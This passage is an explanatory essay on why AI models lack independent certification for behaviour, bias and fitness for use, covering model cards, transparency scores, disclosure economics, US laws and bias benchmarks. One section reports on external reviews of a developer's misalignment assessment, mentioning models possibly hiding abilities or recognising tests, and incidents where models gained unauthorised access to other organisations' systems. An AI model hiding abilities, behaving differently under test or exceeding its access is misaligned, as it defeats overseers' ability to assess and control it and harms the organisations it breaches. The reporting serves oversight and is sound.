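# The missing certification of AI models for behaviour, bias and fitness for use, and the reliance on voluntary disclosure

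## What certification is, and what an AI certificate would have to certify

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a named thing meets a stated requirement. Makers obtain such statements for kettles, medical devices and quality-control systems, and buyers rely on them in place of tests they cannot run themselves. Buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) can ask for independent evidence of how well a supplier protects data, but no widely accepted certificate covers a model's behaviour, its bias or its suitability for a particular task, population and place. Behaviour here means what the model does in response to inputs, including its errors and refusals, and bias means a systematic difference between groups of people in its outputs or errors.

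Suppose a school district wants to buy a chatbot that tutors mathematics. As evidence of security, the supplier can provide a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls over customer data. It can also provide an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, in which a certification body confirms that the supplier manages information security according to an international standard. The district also wants to know whether the chatbot teaches fractions correctly, whether it gives worse explanations to pupils still learning English, and whether it suits eleven-year-olds on the local curriculum. As evidence on these questions, the supplier offers its own documents.

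American public buyers are already in this position. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that agencies use SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a rough sign that an organisation is sound, but have nothing comparable for model behaviour, bias or contextual suitability. The study drew on interviews with 19 suppliers and officials and on 39 completed "FactSheets", a form of 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, an alliance of more than 600 public bodies, asks AI suppliers to answer. The FactSheets are a poor substitute for certification. In 21 of the 39, suppliers gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test data. Suppliers were much better at describing what their products were for.

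This can happen without bad faith. Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that public-records law could give competitors access to their answers, and many suppliers build on another company's model whose training data they have never seen. The model providers' own documentation does not help much either. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that almost all providers poorly documented their work to reduce bias.

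### The vocabulary of assessment

The standard terms come from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC reviewed and confirmed in 2025. Conformity assessment is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", whoever carries it out.

The supplier performs first-party assessment. A consultant who runs the supplier's internal audit under the supplier's control also counts as first-party. A second-party assessor is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as the school district, a central purchasing office or even a consumer group. A third-party assessor must be independent of the supplier and have no user's interest in the product.

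In ISO/IEC vocabulary, an audit gathers relevant information about something and evaluates it objectively to see how far the thing meets requirements set in advance. An audit need not lead to a certificate. Attestation comes later, when someone issues a statement that the thing has met the requirements. This is called a declaration when the supplier issues the statement and certification when a third party does. ISO/IEC have no word for an attestation by the buyer. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. National bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredit certification bodies, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) treats their oversight as a normal condition of a legitimate certificate.

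The fuller version of a SOC 2 report, called type 2, has three components: a description of the supplier's system, a written assertion by management that its controls were well designed and worked throughout a stated period, and an auditor's opinion on that assertion, with the tests and their results. This breakdown comes from Blanco-Best's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to an outside witness's written statement on the US Department of Labor's website. In ISO/IEC terms, management makes a declaration and the auditor adds a third-party attestation. Read literally, the ISO/IEC definition would make that a kind of certification. Accountants do not use the word, and arc42's *SOC 2*, a software-quality reference page, stresses that the outcome is an examination report, not a certificate. Readers have to weigh the results themselves, which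 is one reason auditors restrict the report to people who know the system.

The criteria for a SOC 2 report concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor assesses whether the supplier's controls gave reasonable assurance that it kept its own service commitments. If the supplier never promised correct answers about fractions, for example, the auditor has no such commitment to check.

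An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation runs an activity. The Schwartz Reisman Institute warns that buyers often mistake such certificates for product certificates. Certification bodies issue the two under different rules. The same caution applies to ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for how organisations manage AI.

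### Why an outsider's word is worth having

The supplier knows far more about the chatbot than the district does. Economists call this information asymmetry. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) divides the resulting trouble into a selection problem (which supplier to choose) and a monitoring problem (whether the chosen supplier keeps to the agreement). *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every claim equally, so a firm that pays for careful testing cannot charge more for the result. Publishing a product's weaknesses may even lose the firm money, because regulators, plaintiffs and competitors can use the information against it, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids this risk.

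Cihon and colleagues base their case for certification on two kinds of hidden property. Outsiders can detect "credence attributes" only through repeated observation or at great expense. Bias is one example, since it might show up in ten thousand conversations sorted by the pupils' first language, but not in a single poor explanation. Outsiders cannot detect "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly the supplier tested the chatbot before release, however long they watch. A certifier can collect observations that would be too expensive for any single buyer, and can inspect the rest inside the firm. Firms then have a reason to improve, because buyers can see the outcome.

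Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, as evidence that certification works. Certified companies were more likely to have the standard's management practices, and companies with those practices had better environmental records. This evidence is respectable but correlational, and well-run companies may be the ones that apply for certification. It also concerns how organisations are managed, so extending it to a chatbot's answers relies on analogy.

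Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certificates can mislead. In "symbol-substance decoupling", a firm holds the certificate without meeting the criteria. In "means-ends decoupling", it meets the criteria without achieving the intended good, as when a chatbot passes a test that compares girls with boys but still fails pupils who write in their second language. To guard against false certificates, they recommend repeated assessment by qualified independent assessors who collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork. They judged self-certification of AI systems easy to set up but weak at preventing false certificates.

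### Five parts of a working scheme

ISO/IEC defines a scheme as a set of rules that describes the objects to be assessed, identifies the requirements and provides the method of assessment. Certification also needs someone competent to apply the rules and someone to check later that the result still holds. Electrical safety certification has all five parts. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, has long certified electrical products, such as an ordinary kettle.

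A kettle's certificate covers one design, with a known heating element and known wiring. If the maker changes the element, the certifier has a different design to consider. A chatbot is harder to define because it consists of an underlying model, the supplier's instructions to that model, filters and surrounding software. The supplier or the model's developer can change any of these overnight.

Certification next needs a written requirement with a pass mark, such as a maximum current that may leak to the kettle's casing. For AI, the Schwartz Reisman Institute finds disagreement at an earlier step, over what certification should achieve and who should decide. The research group AlgorithmWatch has catalogued more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI. Most published guidance was never meant to be a basis for conformity assessment, but people already misuse it as one. The institute wants governments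 to set the objectives because only they have a democratic mandate to do so.

The test must be repeatable. Two laboratories that apply the same voltage to the same kettle should get nearly the same reading. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the pass mark has to be a rate, and measuring a rate takes a large sample. Suppose an assessor gives the chatbot 1,000 fraction problems and finds 20 wrong answers. The true error rate then probably lies between about 1 and 3 per cent, which may be good enough for a certificate. But if only 50 of those problems came from pupils learning English, and the chatbot got one of the 50 wrong, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from close to zero to 10 per cent, which is too wide a range to show whether the chatbot is biased against them.

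The assessor must be competent and independent. Kettle makers pay for their own certification, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies will do so voluntarily if people avoid uncertified products. Payment by the assessed company is a known risk to independence, and the paper cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It also found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading AI models had only the access any customer has. They depended on the developers' goodwill for anything more, and sometimes for funding.

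The last step is what ISO/IEC call surveillance, the checks made after the certificate is issued. Inspectors return to the kettle factory to see that the kettles on the line still match the one that passed, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if they do not. Findings about AI go out of date faster. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked experts in fields from aerospace to medical devices what makes certification work. It reported in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that the more detailed a certificate is, the shorter its useful life tends to be.

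A scheme can include most of this and still attract no applicants. In summer 2020 the Maltese government launched a voluntary programme to certify AI systems for a particular use. A dedicated authority would review applications, and an accredited auditor would confirm the findings. When Cihon and colleagues wrote in May 2021, nobody had applied. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recount that SOC 2 spread without any law behind it, because large corporate buyers began to demand it from their suppliers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also compared ten instruments of AI governance and judged that only one, a Swiss consumer mark called the Digital Trust Label, gave the market a strong signal; six gave none. These are their own ratings, in a paper that argues for certification, but the pattern fits the British finding that certification is consistently among the last parts of a governance system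 to mature. CDEI argues that agreed standards and methods of assessment have to come first.

### Three different things to certify

"A certificate for the AI" could mean at least three things, and the object changes each time.

A certificate could cover the model's behaviour. The assessor would then check whether a particular version of the model does what its developer claims, such as answering a set of mathematics problems with the stated accuracy. This kind of certificate would be the easiest for many buyers to share, but it is difficult to assess a model without a specific use in mind. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes an attempt to certify an existing model, for which the researchers needed a real use case and full documentation of the system around the model. They point out that if no development team is taking part, the assessor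 has nobody to ask about gaps in the documentation.

A certificate could cover how the model treats different groups. The scheme would then have to name the groups to compare, obtain enough data on each and choose a definition of fairness. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024), which counts a teaching chatbot among its examples, stresses that some definitions contradict each other. Suppose there are two groups of 100 pupils, and 50 pupils in group A and 20 in group B need extra help. A chatbot that identifies every one of them correctly flags 50 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, so it fails a rule that it must flag both groups at the same rate. If the supplier adjusts it to flag 35 in each group, at least 15 pupils in A go without help they need and at least 15 in B get help they do not need. An assessor can certify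 that the chatbot flags the right pupils or that it flags both groups at the same rate, but not both. The choice is moral and political, and it depends on what the flag is for. Nine of the 14 practitioners and researchers whom Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed raised this dependence on the use case.

A certificate could instead cover the model in a particular setting, such as a school district. The assessment would then include the district's pupils, its curriculum, the teachers who supervise the sessions and what they do when the chatbot goes wrong. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish a system's outputs, which an assessor can measure under controlled conditions, from its outcomes for people once it is in use. A chatbot with excellent outputs may still teach pupils nothing if they use it to copy answers. Findings from one district may not hold in another, so this kind of certificate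 is the hardest to share. The case for leaving everything to a third party is also weaker, because the district holds much of the evidence and may have to do some of the assessing.

The district can ask the same questions about anything a supplier shows it. Did someone examine the company, the model, the model's treatment of groups, or its use in a place like this one? What written requirement did they apply, and was there a pass mark? Who were the examiners, and who paid them? How often do they come back? How much does the buyer still have to take on the developer's word?

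## Model cards and system cards: what developers disclose without a certificate

The school district that wants a mathematics chatbot can often find a model card for the model it runs on. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Nobody outside the company has to check it. In ISO/IEC terms, it is at best a supplier's declaration, and often not even that, because there is no agreed requirement for the model to meet.

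Eight researchers at Google and one at the University of Toronto devised the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every released model. The researchers were responding to commercial products such as face-analysis software, which made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Outsiders had discovered such errors only after the products were in use, and any documentation gave buyers very little information.

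### The nine parts of a model card

A card opens with *model details*: who built the model, when, its version and type, how the developer trained it and where to send complaints. The version number lets a reader match a known fault to the right model, and the developer's name lets a reader look for conflicts of interest. Under *intended use*, the developer lists the uses and users it had in mind and the uses it rules out. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing ruled-out uses from warning labels on food and toys.

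*Factors* are things that might affect how well the model works, including groups of people, equipment such as cameras, and surroundings. For the chatbot, they would include pupils' ages and first languages. *Metrics* covers the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them and any decision thresholds. If the chatbot recommends extra help whenever an internal score passes 0.7, this section should tell the district so. The *evaluation data* section describes the test material. The *training data* section should give the same details about the training material, although Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers could not always provide them and asked for at least basic information, such as how groups were distributed in the data.

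The most important part of the proposal is the section on *quantitative analyses*, where the developer reports results separately for each group. Suppose the chatbot answers correctly for 97 per cent of 900 fluent English speakers and for 77 per cent of 100 pupils still learning English. Its overall score is 95 per cent, and a district that sees only this figure cannot tell that nearly a quarter of the learners get wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups. They cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it had many women in secretarial jobs and many Black workers in its factories, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

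The last two sections, *ethical considerations* and *caveats and recommendations*, cover anything the other sections leave out, such as the use of sensitive data, risks to life, and tests that should still be run.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" sets no pass mark and requires no outside examiner. Developers may adapt the sections and need not reveal proprietary training techniques. Mitchell and colleagues expected market pressure to provide some enforcement. If cards became standard, buyers could compare models, which would give developers a reason to supply the details.

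### From model cards to system cards

The format suited a model with one job, such as the paper's two examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. People can use a general-purpose model in many ways its developer did not specify, so a short list of intended uses cannot cover it. The public also usually encounters such a model as part of a larger product. OpenAI used the name "system card" for a document on its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and again for its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card, about 60 pages long, described work by more than 50 outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and compared the model's answers before and after OpenAI's safety training.

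System cards cover dangers in much more detail than Mitchell and colleagues had asked for, but sometimes include much less about how the developer made the model. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware, the amount of computation and how it constructed the training data, citing competition and safety. Results by group, the core of the original proposal, became one topic among many. Developers also decide for themselves when to publish a card. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

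Some developers now publish even longer documents. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses the chance that the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe.

### What developers leave blank

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (about 43 per cent) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

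To measure completeness, the researchers wrote software that searched each card for keywords linked to seven usual sections. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact. The shares below, for five of those sections, show where developers put their effort.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
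| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and left out how well it worked. Environmental impact was the section least often filled in, and an automated model-building tool had apparently written the text in 542 of the 639 cards that included it. The sections a buyer most needs became rarer, while the share of cards with a training section rose.

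A keyword search can show that a section exists but not whether it is any good. Only 26.9 per cent of the evaluation sections that Liang and colleagues found presented results such as accuracy scores. That is about one card in 25, though the software that sorted sentences by topic may have missed some. The results usually covered the whole test set at once, which is the practice Mitchell and colleagues had set out to end. Among the 100 most downloaded cards, 89.2 per cent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not for use in production, which does more to protect the developer than to inform the buyer.

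*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), a smaller study, sampled 378 Hugging Face cards and compared the contents of each section with what should be there. Metrics appeared in 6.9 per cent of the cards. Even intended use, one of the most common headings, had nothing under it in 31 per cent of cases.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether a detailed card attracts users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, and subtracted the change in 92 similar models whose cards they had left unchanged. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent, with a margin of error from 11 to 48 per cent, while the comparison group showed no significant change.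 In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect.

The researchers suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That explanation is hard to accept, because the holiday fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads. A few models with unusual growth could easily move an average across 16 models. The experiment provides weak evidence that documentation attracts users, but no evidence that accurate documentation attracts more users than flattering documentation.

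These figures are four years old and mostly describe small developers and hobbyists. The companies that make the best-known models have far more staff to document them.

### Scoring the largest companies

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have scored those companies on the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. The researchers choose the companies, gather and score the information, then let each company contest its score. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the history of all three editions.

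| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers' search of public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies, the researchers' search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

The averages are not quite comparable. In 2024 the researchers kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, so much of the rise came from these requests. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, adding harder ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. These changes account for part of the fall from 58 to 41, but companies also disclosed less. Wan and colleagues found companies withholding facts they had once published.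 AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score halved, and the score of the French company Mistral fell by more than two-thirds.

Companies were most secretive about training data, training computation, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They disclosed plenty of test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on those same questions.

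Scores varied widely between companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses consistently scored higher than those that sell to consumers, which suggests that companies disclose more when buyers demand it, although the two groups may differ in other ways too. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these firms want to avoid a bad ranking but see little benefit in a very good one.

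A high score is only indirectly useful to the school district. The index measures whether a company has disclosed something, so a company earns the same point whether the result it publishes is good or bad. None of the 100 indicators in the 2025 list has bias or fairness in its name. A developer's tests for bias would count, if at all, under a general heading for risks.

### Why silence ought to give bad news away

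Economic theory makes a gap between 95 and 14 look odd. If buyers take silence as a bad sign, any developer with something decent to report should report it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, independently derived this result, which economists call unravelling.

Suppose chatbot quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay one dollar per point of expected quality. If every developer keeps quiet, buyers assume the average and pay $50. A developer with a score of 80 is then losing $30, so it discloses, as does every other developer above 50. Buyers now know that a silent developer scores between 0 and 50, so they pay it $25. At that price, every developer above 25 gains by disclosing. The price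 for a silent developer's chatbot falls to $12.50, then to $6.25, and after ten rounds it is below ten cents. Eventually every developer with a score above zero discloses, so buyers learn every score without a law requiring disclosure.

Modest changes to the assumptions leave many developers silent. Boyan Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), added a cost of disclosure. If disclosure costs $10, a developer whose model is worth $20 keeps $10 after disclosing. Staying silent also earns $10, the average value of models worth between $0 and $20, so developers with models worth less than $20 stay silent. If disclosure costs $30, the cut-off rises to $60. For AI companies, the cost includes the legal and competitive risks that Papakonstantinou and colleagues described.

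Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), allowed for sellers who have nothing to disclose. If half of chatbot developers never measured the gap between fluent speakers and learners, and buyers could not tell which half, silence could mean a bad result or no result. In the same example, developers who ran the test would withhold any score below about 41, because buyers could not distinguish them from developers who never ran it. The situation with bias seems similar, since a buyer who finds no figures cannot tell whether the developer produced any.

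The assumption that matters most for certification is that buyers can verify what sellers disclose. If they can't, every developer announces a score of 100, and buyers learn nothing and go back to paying $50. The developer whose chatbot deserves 90 loses $40, and the one whose chatbot deserves 10 gains $40. A model card alone does not let buyers verify the score, whereas a certificate means that an outsider they trust has confirmed it.

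Certification is one of several remedies. Grossman studied warranties, which work because the buyer can claim money if the product fails. Laws against false advertising help when someone can prove that a claim is false. A developer that releases the whole model, together with its test questions and code, lets any competent buyer rerun the test. Kuehnert and colleagues found that most suppliers offer much less.

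In Milgrom's theory, sellers cannot lie but they can be vague, and a wary buyer assumes the worst that the words allow, reading "more than 80 per cent accurate" as 80 per cent. The theory needs buyers who read this sceptically, and a school district with one person in its purchasing office may not.

The transparency index results fit the theory badly. Well-known companies have scored poorly for years without losing their customers, and several disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to bring improvement in many of the weakest areas. However, the index does not measure quality, so it cannot establish that companies that disclose less have worse models.

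### An expert reads a developer's account

Even a long and candid document may be hard to verify. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

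Anthropic supported this conclusion with eight claims. One was that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers. Another was that they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in every setting without the company knowing. Others concerned the monitoring and security barriers that would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. The company also listed weaknesses in its case, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and published a review of the assessment written by its own model, Claude.

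Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any passage, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

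Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. For certification, this doubt matters more than the agreement, because an inspector can't certify a product as safe using a test that a dangerous one might also pass.

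Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert, wary reader could not have made that correction from the public report alone.

METR had met a similar problem earlier in the year. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. The reviewers did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion, even after they had seen additional non-public material.

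Evaluators who are given more access may still be unable to publish the evidence they rely on. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but readers still cannot check the reasoning themselves.

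*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on how much AI was accelerating its research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up vaguely, as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. Milgrom's wary reader would have correctly assumed that "not yet" 2 meant only just below it, but many ordinary readers probably pictured something smaller.

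Outside scrutiny can improve a developer's account even before the reviewer writes anything. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from a set of records that the search had missed. Staff came across those records while assembling material for METR. The first account was therefore incomplete, although it was honest as far as anyone can tell. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

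None of this would tell the school district whether the chatbot can teach fractions. METR was asking about catastrophes, and most of its difficulties arise because the science of assessing them is immature. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature given the evidence available. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. The district's questions are easier, because an assessor can count wrong answers to fraction problems, but the district has no one with the money and access to do so.

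### Who carries the burden

Without a shared check, each buyer must repeat the tests or go without. Suppose a proper test of the chatbot, with enough English learners in the sample to reveal a gap, costs $40,000, and the result is worth $5,000 to each of 300 districts, or $1.5 million in total. A district that paid for the test alone would spend $40,000 to save $5,000. If all 300 ran their own tests, they would spend $12 million, mostly to repeat the same findings. A few large districts will probably test anyway, and the rest will rely on the model card.

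Small suppliers face the same problem when they choose a model. A five-person firm that builds a tutor on another company's model must decide whether that model is good enough, but it has little power to demand the training data or detailed test results. Anything the developer left out of its card will also be missing from the firm's answers to the district.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that someone harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that this kind of documentation serves practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. A pupil who gets worse explanations from a chatbot did not choose it, will probably never see its card, and cannot compare their lessons with other pupils'. If the developer did not publish results by first language, the pupil's parents have no evidence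 to cite.

### What the law now compels

Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish some of the information found in system cards. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release such a model, they must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, these larger developers must summarise their assessments of that risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include the release details and risk summaries in a model card or system card.

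SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the large developers. The risk of a penalty for lying supplies some of the missing verification that the unravelling argument depends on. But the state has to find the lie first, and companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish.

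SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm from a chatbot that teaches fractions badly to English learners falls far below that threshold. The law does not require developers to disclose a model's accuracy at a given task, differences between groups, or suitability for a school.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in scope. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither state requires an outsider to confirm what developers publish, though Illinois has passed a law that does. European law has separate documentation duties for general-purpose models. The state rules may not last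 in their present form. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden much state law.

The federal government has more influence as a customer. In July 2025 an executive order required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy, issued memorandum M-26-04, which requires agencies buying a language model to ask the vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to send feedback. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results, where the use calls for it. The order discourages them from demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or other sensitive technical data.

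This makes the card, which began as a suggestion in an academic paper, a condition of sale. The memorandum does not set a pass mark for the card or require a third party to examine it. "Bias" in this guidance also means political slant, so a vendor could satisfy the guidance without comparing fluent speakers with learners. An earlier memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, is closer to the district's concerns. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who receives a benefit, before they use it. The duty falls on the buyer and does not extend to school districts.

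### The case for disclosure

Disclosure has serious advantages over certification, and the most obvious is speed. A developer can publish a card on the day it releases a model and correct the card the next day. If certification is slow, customers might no longer use the model by the time the certificate is issued.

Writing a model card also takes little time. Hugging Face's employee spent 40 minutes on each one. A student who shares a model for free can spare that time but cannot afford to hire an assessor. If only certified models could be released to the public, large companies could most easily afford the certification. The 40 minutes covers only the writing, though. A good bias test costs the same whether the result goes into a card or a certificate, which may partly explain why so many evaluation sections are empty.

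The best argument for voluntary disclosure is that it can adapt while people are still working out what to ask. A certificate needs a fixed requirement, and a bad requirement can misdirect effort for years. When people began to worry that models might conceal their abilities or recognise tests, developers could add pages on these problems without waiting for a committee. Cotra argues that shared standards will have to grow out of published evidence, because companies learn each other's methods mainly from public documents and outside scientists have little else to work with. If evaluators publish their evidence too, readers can judge the evaluators. There is some encouragement in the 2024 transparency index, for which companies disclosed, on simple request, a good deal of information they had never published.

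This defence is strong for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. It is much weaker for a chatbot's error rate on fractions, or for the gap in that rate between fluent speakers and language learners. Statisticians have long known how to measure such things, so a developer that leaves them out of its card cannot claim that the science is too new.

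## Why a test score for a general-purpose model does not carry over to a use

A school district with enough money could count a chatbot's wrong answers to a set of fraction problems, but the result would describe only that version of the chatbot on those problems. A certificate would also have to cover other problems, other pupils and next month's version, and there is little evidence that results for general-purpose models carry over to them.

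Bias is the best-studied example. Developers usually test for it with a benchmark, a standard set of test items with a fixed scoring method. In the popular Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a model may have to guess whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, knowing almost nothing about either. Google and Anthropic have both used BBQ and presented lower scores as a reduction in bias. But hardly anyone uses a chatbot to answer questions like that. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether short benchmarks predict bias in longer, more ordinary work. The paper calls the short benchmarks "trick tests" and its own alternative RUTEd evaluation, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

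### The bedtime-story experiment

The experiment concerned gender and occupation, the subject of about 17 per cent of bias evaluations. The researchers took 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For the short test, adapted from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they gave a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measured the probability that the next word was male ("he", "his", "boy") or female.

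For the realistic tests, the researchers asked each model for three kinds of text about a person in each occupation: a bedtime story, a character sketch of the kind product designers use, and a short paragraph for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task. The researchers classed each text as male or female by its more common pronouns.

They then scored every test in three ways:

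- *Neutrality* is the average gap between the male and female shares, whichever is larger.
- *Skew* is the average of the male share minus the female share, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out.
- *Stereotype* is the average share of texts that match the occupation's majority gender, minus the share that do not.

Measures of bias can disagree even about a simple case. Suppose one model makes 90 per cent of nurses women and 90 per cent of mechanics men. It scores 0.8 for neutrality, 0.8 for stereotype and zero for skew, where a higher score means more bias. A second model makes every nurse and every mechanic a man, so it scores 1 for neutrality, zero for stereotype and 1 for skew. The second model is more biased on neutrality and skew, but the first is more biased on stereotype.

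Lum and colleagues ranked the models from least to most biased on the short test and on each realistic one, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Character sketches | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

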